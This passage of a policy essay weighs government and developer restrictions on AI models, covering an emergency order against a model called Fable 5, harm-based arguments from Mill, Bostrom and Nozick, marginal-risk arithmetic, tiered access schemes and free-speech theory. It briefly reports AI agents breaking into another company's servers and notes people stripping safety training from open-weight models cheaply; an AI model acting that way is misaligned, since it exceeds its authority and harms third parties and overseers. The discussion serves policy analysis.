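The best defence of the June order is that Fable 5 was already in public use, so anyone who knew the technique could have tried it that evening. A public consultation would have taken months and alerted attackers to the weakness. Even a few days' notice would have given a hostile intelligence service time to use the model heavily before it was shut off. Officials could not know in an afternoon how much the technique unlocked, and hospitals and power companies would have borne the risk if they had waited to find out.

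IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considers export control the wrong instrument for a contested safety intervention, but suggests that it may have been the only legal tool immediately available to the government. If so, Congress is partly to blame for not providing a better one.

These arguments justify acting before a hearing and keeping the technique secret, but not withholding the general reason and the legal basis. Bloomberg's publication of the letter did not help attackers, because Lutnick had put no technical details in it. The case for secrecy also weakened as the days passed. Protect Democracy points out that after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical account within about six weeks.

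An emergency is a much weaker excuse for the August framework, which the government wrote over two months and intends to use repeatedly. The government has good reason to keep the benchmarks classified, since they could reveal which capabilities it fears most. It may also have reason to conceal the partners' names, because criminals might target organisations that hold a powerful hacking tool. But it could publish the procedure and the criteria for choosing partners without revealing the benchmarks or the names.

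Suppose Sacks was right about the danger, and a hostile service would have used Fable 5 to attack hospitals that weekend. The order would have prevented serious harm, and the public would have had good reason to welcome it. But Commerce would still have stretched its statute, singled out one company and given users no way to object. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos. It nevertheless wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. With such a power, Commerce could have legitimately suspended Fable 5 for a few days while experts tested it, even if they then found that Anthropic was right and the technique was harmless.

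## The argument from harm

Even with a lawful emergency power, a government needs a reason each time it restricts a model. The usual reason is that someone could use the model to hurt other people. As an argument, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some uses of general-purpose AI would gravely harm people other than the user.
2. Access to the model makes those harms more likely.
3. Punishing the offender afterwards comes too late.
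4. Less restrictive measures would fail to prevent the harm.
5. Therefore the state may restrict access.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if all four premises are true. Cars kill people, more driving means more deaths, prison sentences don't undo those deaths, and speed limits have not ended fatal crashes, but hardly anyone concludes that the state may ban private cars. The argument also needs the premise that preventing the harm matters more than what lawful users would lose.

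### Which harms count

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that only harm to others can justify coercing someone, and that even such harm does not always justify it. Someone who wins a post in a competitive examination hurts the losers, but Mill thought society should intervene only if the winner used force, fraud or treachery. On this view, a government could not withhold a model merely because it would put translators out of work.

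The argument from harm depends on severe harms, such as shutting down a hospital or releasing a pathogen. The premise that AI helps people cause such harms is fairly secure for hacking, since attackers were using AI to break into computers in 2026, but more speculative for mass killing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for caution about open-weight models, acknowledges that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them.

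### How much risk access adds

Suppose that 100 million people use a model, that one in a million of them is malicious, and that each malicious user has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year. These invented numbers give 100 malicious users and 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 expected disasters a year, or about one a decade.

Some of those people could have caused a disaster anyway, with textbooks, older software or another model. If each person's chance of causing one is 0.1% with the model and would be 0.08% without it, access adds only 0.02 percentage points. The expected number of extra disasters is then 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. This is the model's marginal risk, and a perfectly enforced ban on the model could not prevent more than that.

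The difference matters when we compare a ban's benefits with lawful users' losses. If a disaster costs $10 billion, the total expected damage is $1 billion a year, or $10 per user, but the model adds only $200 million of that, or $2 per user. A ban would therefore do more harm than good if losing the model cost the average user more than $2 a year. If a disaster costs $10 trillion, the break-even point rises to $2,000 a year, and a ban looks much more reasonable.

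Defenders also use the model. If this stopped a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, expected disasters would fall from 0.1 to 0.08 a year, and wide access would add no risk overall.

Real estimates of marginal risk are harder to find. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on troubleshooting and practical know-how relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same. Someone who wanted that help could already get it from the Chinese models, so the release probably added little risk. But the scores do not show how much any of these models adds to what a person could do with a textbook.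 Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on the same kind of comparison with rival models.

Comparing each model only to its rivals can hide how much risk the models add together. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so the baseline keeps rising. Suppose a malicious user has a 0.08% chance of causing a disaster, and five developers each release a model that adds 0.02 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but together they have raised the chance to 0.18%.

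Robert Nozick observed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that acts can each be too safe to worry anyone and still add up to a serious danger for which no single person is responsible. He thought banning every such act would be needlessly strict, but without a total ban, someone must decide which ones to allow. Marginal risk compared with rival models is therefore the right measure for an order against one developer, like the one in June. But a legislature considering a rule for every model with a given capability should compare the world with that capability to the world without it.

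The risk of harm also depends on who can use the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes so much hardware and expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. This leaves fewer people to worry about. They are more capable, but they are also the most likely to find another way to do harm if they can't use the model.

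### When punishment comes too late

An extortionist wants to stay free and spend the ransom, so the threat of prison somewhat deters him if the police can reach him. Punishment works less well when the victims are dead, the offender could never pay for the damage, or he doesn't care about being caught.

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), takes the last case to its extreme. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept such a simple method secret for long, or removed all the glass and batteries from circulation. Most people would never have used it, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 of today's eight billion people, would destroy a city even at great cost to themselves,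 for instance out of hatred or delusion. No threat of punishment would deter these people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom hypothesises that technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false.

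In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, as people often claim, whether with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely, extreme cases produces bad policy, as lawyers say hard cases make bad law. The missing data is a good reason not to assume that AI has already brought the world close to easy nukes, but a weaker reason to think it never will, because a single discovery could make mass killing easy without any earlier trend.

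Bostrom's general remedy is surveillance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers can send a drone or a police unit to investigate. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of global output. They would have to build the system before they needed it, since they might have only hours or days of warning.

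Such a system could itself cause a catastrophe. Bostrom concedes that it could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. Keeping the system on standby would not remove the danger, because a later government could switch it on. He leaves open whether the protection would justify these risks.

Access rules could avoid some of this. People can find glass anywhere, but if a model runs only on its developer's machines, the developer controls access to it and can refuse dangerous requests without watching anyone's home. Bostrom similarly suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that individuals would not need their own machines. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, though, access becomes much harder to control, as it is with glass.

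Access rules are also least effective against the most dangerous tools. Suppose a rule keeps half of the 100 malicious users away from a model. If each user has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the rule lowers the probability of at least one disaster that year from about 9.5% to 4.9%. If the tool is so powerful that each has a 10% chance, the probability falls only from 99.997% to 99.5%. An imperfect rule is therefore worth having against a moderate danger, but a rule against something like easy nukes would have to stop nearly every malicious user.

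### Mill's poisons and the less restrictive means

Mill accepted that the state may act to prevent crimes. But he thought governments could abuse prevention far more easily than punishment, because they can truthfully say that almost any freedom makes some crime easier. This is especially true of general-purpose AI, because it helps with nearly everything.

Mill used the sale of poisons as his example. If people used poisons only for murder, the state would be right to ban them, but people also need them for innocent and useful purposes, and a ban cannot stop the murderer without stopping everyone else. Mill approved of warning labels, since any buyer would want to know that a drug was dangerous. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase because it would always make poison expensive to get for legitimate uses, and sometimes impossible. He preferred a register in which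 the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, the seller might also have to bring in a witness. These rules would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection, with very little burden on honest buyers.

Mill thought it was unjustified to limit the number of pubs to discourage drinking, because this inconvenienced everyone when only some would drink too much. He accepted a special restriction on someone already convicted of violence while drunk. That is closer to screening individual users than to restricting a model for everybody.

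A developer that hosts a model could keep Mill's register. It could ask a hospital's security engineer for a name and a purpose before searching the hospital's code for flaws, and keep the record in case someone attacked the hospital. This would help against an extortionist who fears arrest but not against someone in the apocalyptic residual. A register of every request would also reveal much more than the poison book did. A Victorian might have signed for arsenic a few times in a lifetime, but people ask a general-purpose model about their health, their marriage and their work. Such a record would come uncomfortably close to Bostrom's Panopticon, so the register would have to be limited to a short list of dangerous requests.

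Once a model's weights are public, no seller can keep a register of its users. People have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Removing dangerous material from the training data shows some promise, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes technical safeguards for open-weight models as immature overall. So the premise that milder measures fail is much stronger when a developer is about to publish a dangerous model's weights than when it sells access to a hosted model. For the hosted model, a better filter and a narrow register of users may well be enough.

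### Whether danger can defeat a right

Philosophers have had a similar argument about guns. Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, presumes that people may do as they like unless there is a reason to stop them. Owning a gun makes it easier to hurt someone, but the owner must still separately decide to do so. Huemer concludes that people have a prima facie right to own a gun, which strong enough reasons can override. Harm to society may be such a reason, but it does not show that the right never existed. The same reasoning would give people a prima facie right to use a general-purpose model.

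Hugh LaFollette, a philosopher whom Huemer criticises, asks whether a right protects a fundamental interest, meaning one that matters to a good life whatever a person's particular aims. He thinks the right to free speech does and a right to own guns does not. In his view, people have at most a derivative right to guns, based on a general right to be left alone, and the state may limit that derivative right if doing so effectively protects the public. He also notes that one person's decision to drive drunk might hurt someone, while a policy of allowing drunk driving certainly will. He thinks the same is true of a policy of allowing private guns, if the evidence against guns is good enough.

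General-purpose AI does better than guns on LaFollette's criteria. It is useful for almost any aim and, unlike guns, was not designed to injure people. But it is still a means to a good life rather than part of one, so he would presumably let the state restrict it on good evidence. Both philosophers accept that a right to a dangerous tool can be overridden, but they disagree about how much harm that takes.

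Huemer argues that it is wrong to ban guns unless the ban saves many times as many lives as are lost because of it. He imagines a killer breaking into a house while an accomplice runs off with the gun that the victim keeps by the bed. He thinks the accomplice has done something comparable to murder, and that it is wrong to murder one person even to save several others. Crummett and Swenson, in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*, rank the appeal to self-defence among the strongest arguments against gun control. A hospital could make a similar complaint if the government took away the model that would have found the flaw in its software before an extortionist did. Huemer doesn't give an exact ratio, but if the benefits of a ban had to be ten times its costs, the break-even loss in the earlier example would fall from $2 per user to 20 cents.

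Nicholas Dixon and Jeff McMahan reply that a gun ban doesn't violate the right of self-defence if it makes everyone safer overall. Huemer (2019) rejects this in *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*, because he thinks the right limits what a state may do to a person even for the sake of general safety. His argument has less force against most AI rules, because it concerns a ban on all private guns, and he accepts that taking away someone's best defence is less wrong if they have others. A filter that blocks attack code but still lets the model help the hospital find its security flaws leaves the hospital most of its defence, while a total ban on the model might not.

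Another point from the gun debate applies more directly to AI. According to an essay in Oxford's *Practical Ethics*, the statistics gun advocates cite show, at most, what happens when cooperative people give up their guns and determined criminals keep theirs. A rule covering only hosted models could have the same effect if hospitals obeyed it and extortionists switched to open-weight models.

### Paying the people who lose access

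Nozick defended strong natural rights, but he found no principled way to say how likely a harm must be before imposing the risk of it violates someone's rights. A cutoff for expected harm, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, would rule out much of ordinary life if stealing a penny violates a right, because the cutoff would then have to be a penny's worth of expected harm.

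Nozick considered three policies for a risky act. Society could forbid it, allow it if the person compensates anyone it hurts, or allow it if the person compensates everyone it puts at risk. Compensation after the fact is useless if a malicious user causes a disaster, since no individual could pay for it. Compensating everyone at risk would be fairer, but Nozick thought the cost of working out and making all those payments would be enormous.

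A society that forbids a risky act may owe compensation to the people it stops. A person with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, and losing the right to drive is a serious disadvantage where people depend on cars. Nozick argued that the people who gain security from the ban must make up for that disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. In his view, they owe nothing to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on others, or to a manufacturer who must give up a dangerous process but has other profitable ones.

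Under this principle, a government that took a model away from a hospital's security engineer might have to provide a supervised version or pay for a security firm. The principle also discourages excessive bans. In the $10 billion disaster example, the public gains $200 million a year from a perfect ban, so it should not want the ban if fair compensation would cost more than that.

Deciding who qualifies for compensation is harder. Nozick noted that almost any act is normal under one description and unusual under another. Playing Russian roulette, for example, can also be described as having fun. Asking a model to find software flaws could count as using a computer, which nearly everyone does, or as operating a hacking tool, which few people do. Nozick therefore asked whether a ban leaves someone worse off than people normally are. By that standard, the case for compensation gets stronger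 as AI becomes an ordinary part of work.

One can accept that harmless people deserve something for giving up a useful tool without accepting Nozick's account of how states arise. Critics reject much of the theory around this principle. In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) calls Nozick's treatment of risky acts radically mistaken. In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, Warren (2026) argues that Nozick's justification of the state fails at every step.

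### When the worst case has no limit or nobody knows the odds

The calculation so far assumed a disaster of a fixed size. Suppose that disasters ten times as large are only one-tenth as frequent. A $10 billion disaster with a marginal frequency of 0.02 a year adds $200 million to the expected annual damage. So does a $100 billion disaster at 0.002 a year, a $1 trillion disaster at 0.0002, and so on. If disasters have no maximum size, the total is infinite, and any restriction that reduced the risk even slightly would seem worth any finite cost.

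This reasoning would justify too much, including closing chemistry departments if they raised the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. The worst case of restriction also has no obvious limit. Bostrom himself warns that political progress might end for good if a pernicious ideology captured a world government. When the possible loss is infinite whether or not a government restricts access, it can't decide by multiplying probabilities by losses. It would do better to ask which catastrophe is more likely, and to demand evidence of a specific way the model could cause one.

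Unknown probabilities cause a different problem, because whoever has the most alarming estimate would effectively set the policy. If experts think the marginal figure could equally well be 0.0002, 0.02 or 2 disasters a year, the average is about 0.67. That is more than thirty times the middle estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the highest.

But the highest estimate is also the easiest to check, because if it were right, a year without a disaster would have a probability of only about 13%. After one such year, the average estimate should fall from 0.67 to about 0.14. The absence of catastrophic misuse is therefore some evidence against the highest estimates, so *Beyond the Binary* goes too far in warning against mistaking it for evidence of safety. But that absence hardly helps distinguish an estimate of 0.02 from one of 0.0002, and a much more capable model would make the old record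 less relevant.

A society can safely learn this way only if it could recover from the first disaster. If one mistake could kill millions, it should try to narrow the range of risk estimates before release by testing how much more people can do with the model than without it. That supports delaying release during testing, but not a permanent ban based only on the fact that nobody knows the odds.

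## Restricting the capability, the user or the use

If testing shows that a model could help someone cause a disaster, a government or developer can respond in three ways. It can withhold the dangerous capability from everyone, give it only to selected users, or leave it open and punish people who misuse it.

### What generality costs

Some tools have so few lawful uses that banning them loses almost nothing. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of DeepNude, an app that removed people's clothes in photographs. But the knowledge that makes a tool dangerous often also makes it useful, even when the tool is fairly specialised. MegaSyn, for example, is a program that designs drug molecules and normally avoids toxic ones. In 2021 two researchers reversed that setting so that it favoured toxic molecules instead. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it produced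 a list of over 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. MegaSyn could avoid poisons only because it could predict which molecules were poisonous, so removing that ability would have made it worse at designing safe drugs.

A general-purpose model has this problem in almost every field. Writing a fraudulent email that fools a particular person takes the same skills as writing a good marketing email, so a model that couldn't write the fraudulent one would also be bad at marketing.

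Developers therefore usually leave the capability in the model and filter requests, but filters are also blunt. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, so even a student revising for a biology exam probably got the weaker model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists, but it thought misuse could be catastrophic, and the block allowed it to release the model for other subjects.

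### Three responses compared

Withholding a capability from everyone requires no information about users and treats them all alike, but every lawful user loses it. Giving access only to selected users preserves some lawful use, but someone must decide whom to trust, and citizens end up with different levels of access.

Penalising misuse leaves the capability unrestricted. Anderljung and Hazell observe that the law usually works this way, partly because police and courts can look at what a person actually did, which a developer can't know when a request arrives. The law can punish an attempt or an unauthorised entry into a network before anyone gets hurt, but only after the offender has decided to act.

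Anderljung and Hazell judge whether a restriction is worth having by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of lawful use. The targetedness ratio measures how much the restriction reduces misuse compared with how much it reduces lawful use. If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys.

In the earlier example, a model with 100 million users adds $200 million a year to expected damage. If each user gains $50 a year from it, the lawful value is $5 billion and the value ratio is 0.04. A perfect ban stops all misuse and all lawful use, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and the product of the two ratios is 0.04, which means the ban costs 25 times as much as it saves. A restriction that stopped 99% of misuse and only 1% of lawful use would have a targetedness ratio of 99 and a product of about 4,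 so it would save about four times as much as it cost.

### Screening 100 million people

In the same example, 100 of the 100 million users are malicious. A screen that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 99 malicious people and 999,999 innocent ones. Only about one flagged person in 10,000 would be malicious.

Although this screen is 99% accurate, a flag from it is much less than 99% likely to be right, because malicious users are rare. Ignoring that rarity is called the base-rate fallacy. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* does the same calculation for a city of one million people with 100 terrorists, where an equally accurate system flags 99 terrorists and 9,999 law-abiding residents.

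The screen still passes the cost-benefit test. It prevents $198 million of expected damage, while a million people lose $50 each, or $50 million in total. But those people have done nothing to deserve the loss, and they probably won't be a random sample of users. Security engineers and virologists are much more likely than translators to ask questions that look like an attacker's.

Reviewing the million flagged cases for ten minutes each would take about 170,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 80 people. Schneier (2007) argues in *How to Not Catch Terrorists* that this kind of screening works only when attacks are reasonably common, attackers fit a clear profile and false alarms have minor consequences. Terrorist plots meet none of these conditions. Screening works for credit card fraud because thieves used about 1% of American cards each year when he wrote, their spending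 followed familiar patterns, and a false alarm led only to a phone call.

Catastrophic misuse of AI is also very rare, but a developer can reduce the harm from false alarms by refusing a single request instead of closing the account. It can also reduce the number of false alarms by screening only people who ask for something dangerous. If 100,000 users, including all 100 malicious ones, ever asked for working attack code, the same screen would flag 999 innocent people and 99 malicious ones, so one flag in eleven would be correct. One reviewer could check all the flags in about five weeks.

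### How tiered access works

Tiered access uses this advantage by making people who want a dangerous capability apply for it and prove that they can be trusted with it. The two main working examples are Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026, and OpenAI's Daybreak. Both loosen the cybersecurity filters for approved users and leave ordinary models available to others. OpenAI says Daybreak has approved 2,000 organisations. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a broader scheme that would sort all AI systems into tiers.

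| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Toh and Jain's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red | Learning, Exploration, Frontier |
| Who can get in | Individuals in the lowest tier only; organisations in all three | Adults in Blue; organisations in both | Anyone in the lowest; identified users in the middle, as capability rises; vetted organisations in the highest |
| Who decides | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | OpenAI | Public bodies or independent evaluators |
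| Evidence | Identity, account security and a description of the work; higher tiers need more | Identity, account security, intended use | For placing a model: its declared purpose and safety tests |
| After a refusal | Reapply after seven days | Another attempt in some cases | No appeal process |

A hospital's security engineer could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access with a passport and a description of the job, and should hear back in about two days. Red Team Access, for people who test defences by attacking them, requires more proof. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide a recent report, contract or client reference.

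Appeals are the weakest part of both companies' schemes, since neither offers an independent review. OpenAI says its support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. It also removed some Blue users' access because of its own technical error, then told them to reapply with no guarantee of success. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports being unable to pass OpenAI's checks, although Anthropic had approved them immediately. Because the two companies vet users separately, the researcher could at least keep working with Anthropic's models.

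Anthropic's figures on banned accounts suggest that appeals matter, because they restore accounts that people and organisations would otherwise have lost. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals. In the previous six months, the share was about 3% of 52,000 appeals. The bans had many causes, including opening an account from an unsupported country. People with a good case are also more likely to appeal, so the 11% can't be applied to all 11.4 million bans.

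Nobody can appeal against a restriction they don't know about. Fable 5 at first limited help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible (Fortune, 2026). In a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2026), the company said that hidden safeguards can be narrower and flag fewer innocent people, because users cannot probe them. Anderljung and Hazell make a similar point about speed cameras, which work less well when drivers know where they are. But a developer can tell users that it has refused a request, and broadly why, while keeping the details of its detector secret, just as drivers are told about a speeding fine even if the cameras are hidden.

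### Who should run the tiers

Toh and Jain want public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the tiers because no one independently verifies the results when developers classify their own models. They would keep the strongest models' weights unpublished. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from the open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. If safety training is that easy to remove, testing a model before publication reveals little about the versions that others will make from it.

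Under this proposal, a regulator rates each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings determines the system's tier. This rule is cautious, but it brings back the problem of generality, because a single dangerous capability raises the tier of the whole model. A translator would lose access along with an extortionist, unless the regulator rated a filtered version as a separate system.

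A deeper problem is that their formula for the permissible breadth of access leaves out the value of lawful use. Access ranges from 0, when nobody can use a system, to 1, when anyone can download it anonymously. The regulator allows the widest access at which expected risk stays below a maximum it has chosen. Two equally risky models would therefore get the same access even if one helped doctors save thousands of lives and the other wrote advertising slogans. Anderljung and Hazell's ratios are better here because they include what lawful users lose. Choosing the maximum risk is also a political decision, which elected lawmakers should probably make.

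Toh and Jain concede that their scheme concentrates capability among fewer people and that weights will sometimes leak. They also say that access to the strongest systems should depend on legitimate need, but they do not explain how a person would prove that need.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey argue that the June export order hurt allied countries' defenders while attackers could still use open-weight models or abuse ordinary commercial accounts. They want governments to publish their criteria for restricting models, and developers to build schemes that preserve access for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders when others lose it.

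The evidence on attackers is mixed, but keeping the best closed models from them does seem to deny them some capability, at least until open-weight models catch up. In July, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model. On a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. On a harder test of 41 software flaws, it never managed to run arbitrary code, which the best closed models did for about 20 of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got these results from them.

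Priority for allies also creates a new inequality. A hospital outside the alliance may be as careful as a French one, and its patients are as vulnerable. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a government that restores access selectively can use it as a diplomatic bargaining chip, and note that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with Washington. Their demand for published criteria would do more good if the criteria were based on the hospital's security instead of its government's foreign policy.

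They draw on a proposal by Shaun Ee and colleagues, *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), under which some defenders would keep access to even the most dangerous cyber capabilities. It ranks defenders by how securely they could use a tool and how many others depend on them. This is a sensible way to reduce risk, but it gives small businesses low priority. The proposal partly addresses this by favouring software suppliers and security firms, whose work also protects their customers.

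### Ranks among equal citizens

Doctors can prescribe morphine and their patients can't, but few patients feel like second-class citizens because of it. A medical licence depends on meeting published standards of competence, which other people can also try to meet, and a doctor accused of misconduct gets a hearing. The doctor's privilege is acceptable largely because it serves patients, who can still get morphine when they need it.

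Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses are even more exclusive. Most people have no use for a live virus, though, and they benefit from vaccines without entering the laboratory. Clearance also gives a virologist no advantage in renting a flat or starting a business.

Tiered access to AI can work similarly. Anthropic's programme loosens only the cybersecurity filters for approved users, who face the same biology filters as everyone else. It also lets approved security firms apply to use the models on customers' behalf, so a small hospital could hire such a firm, much as a patient goes to a doctor. But the hospital would have to pay, and if most small hospitals could not afford the fees, the comparison with medicine would be much less convincing.

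Restricting access by nationality is worse than restricting it by competence, because a foreign engineer can study to meet a competence requirement but not a nationality requirement. A government may have good reason to exclude people who work for a hostile intelligence service, but that is a reason to check who applicants work for rather than their nationality.

Selecting users by employer is easier to defend, because organisations can run background checks, control their staff's devices and answer for misuse. Both companies reserve their higher tiers for organisations. But an independent tester with the same skills has to join or set up a firm to qualify, and someone who loses a job loses access too. Part of this would be fixed by giving security testers a personal licence that they keep when they change employers, as doctors do, with supervision attached to the more dangerous work.

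Selecting users by political favour can't be defended this way, since supporting the government doesn't make anyone safer to trust with attack code. It also gives a security firm that fears losing access a reason not to criticise a minister, even if the minister never threatens it. There is no evidence that Anthropic or the US government chooses members of the Specialized tier on political grounds. But the government helps review every application for that tier, and a rejected firm can't ask an independent body to check whether politics played a role.

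Even a fair test can create an unfair society if too much depends on passing it. OpenAI and Anthropic require users to pass a test for a fairly short list of security tasks, while Toh and Jain would put entire frontier models in the top tier. People who can't get help with attack code can still compete for nearly every job, but those who have to use a much weaker model for everything might not be able to if employers came to expect the stronger one.

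## Whether access to AI deserves the protection given to speech

So far, this report has treated the loss of a model as a harm that a government may impose if doing so prevents enough other harm. Speech normally gets stronger protection. A democracy doesn't ban a book just because the harm it will probably cause slightly exceeds the pleasure of reading it. If access to AI deserves similar protection, a government can't justify a restriction merely by showing that its benefits outweigh its harms.

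People who think access to AI deserves this protection usually claim that a model's code is speech, that its outputs are speech people have a right to receive, or that AI is an instrument of thought, so restricting it restricts thinking. Advocates often don't separate these claims. EFF, for instance, argues both that "code is speech" and that freedom of expression requires access to tools such as large language models.

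The claims would protect different people. If code is speech, a developer may have a right to publish its weights, but that right doesn't help a student if the developer chooses to sell a filtered service instead. If outputs are speech, the student has a complaint when the government orders the filter, even if the developer willingly complies. If AI is an instrument of thought, the student might have a complaint against anyone who withholds it.

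### Truth, self-government and autonomy

Mill made the argument from truth in the second chapter of *On Liberty*. He argued that people who silence an opinion assume they can't be wrong about it, yet the opinion may be true or partly true. He also thought that even a false opinion is useful, because people who never have to defend a true belief come to hold it as a prejudice and forget what it means.

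This argument supports a right to receive a model's outputs on anything people dispute. If a government made developers train their models not to criticise its vaccine policy, users would hear fewer objections and officials would discover their mistakes more slowly. The argument also covers source code that researchers publish to explain a method, since others can then test whether the method works. It gives less support for protecting a program that breaks into a hospital's network. The network's flaw is worth knowing about, but the hospital can learn of it without everyone else receiving a program that exploits it.

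Mill made a similar distinction in his next chapter. He wrote that a newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The newspaper's readers have time to think and the dealer has time to reply, but no reply can stop a piece of attack code from working.

The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn gave a different reason in *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948). Citizens who govern themselves need to hear whatever bears on the questions they decide. He had in mind a town meeting, where the chair can stop people from talking out of turn but can't exclude a view because it seems dangerous. He cared less that everyone speak than that "everything worth saying shall be said". Because the theory is about listeners, it doesn't obviously need a human speaker. *Governing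 AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favours government approval before developers release dangerous models, accepts that voters may listen to a model even though it is only a tool and has no vote.

This theory gives citizens a very strong claim to a model's answer about what a tax bill would do, but hardly any claim to its help with a wedding speech or a spreadsheet. Meiklejohn later extended his theory to science, education and the arts because voters need them to develop good judgement. Much of what people do with a general-purpose model would still fall outside it.

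T. M. Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression" (1972) begins with people who see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. Such people could not let the state protect them from arguments. Scanlon concluded that a government may not justify restricting speech by citing either the harm of acquiring false beliefs or the harmful acts that people commit merely because the speech convinced them those acts were worth committing.

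Scanlon then imagined a misanthropic inventor who discovers how to make nerve gas in a kitchen from petrol, table salt and urine. He thought the law could stop the inventor from handing out the recipe just as clearly as it could stop him from handing out the gas in aerosol cans. The recipe equips people who already want to kill, rather than persuading anyone to do so.

Scanlon's principle therefore protects a model that argues brilliantly for abolishing the police, but not one that writes attack code for an extortionist. Nor does it protect access for the hospital's security engineer, who wants the same code for a good purpose. The principle only rules out certain justifications for restrictions, and the risk that extortionists would use the code against hospitals isn't one of them. Scanlon decided in 1979 that his principle was too rigid, partly because it seemed to forbid restrictions on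 cigarette advertising. But the distinction between persuading people and equipping them doesn't depend on the principle being absolute.

Autonomy also best supports the idea of AI as an instrument of thought. A model that explains a court letter to someone who can't follow it helps them weigh the reasons in it and decide for themselves. But schools, sleep and stimulant drugs also help people think, and nobody concludes that the state may never regulate stimulants. AI would deserve more protection than these only if using it were closer to the act of thinking.

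In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that an object can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. Because Otto always carries the notebook, consults it easily and trusts what he finds there, they argued that it is part of his mind in the way that memory is part of other people's. Some users now consult a model almost as constantly, but a model fits the argument less well, because a company can change a hosted model overnight and a sensible user checks its answers. Even if a model were part of its user's mind, that would mainly be a reason not to take the whole model away, since refusing to provide new information, such as a nerve gas recipe, doesn't remove any part of the user's mind.

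### The licensing of the press

England once required permission to use the printing press, which, like a general-purpose model, serves almost any purpose. Seventeenth-century printers used their presses for sermons, almanacs and calls to rebellion. In June 1643, during the Civil War, Parliament ordered that nobody print a book or pamphlet until an official licenser had approved it and the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, had registered it. The guild's officers could search for unlicensed presses and seize them. This was an access rule because even a printer with a harmless almanac needed permission.

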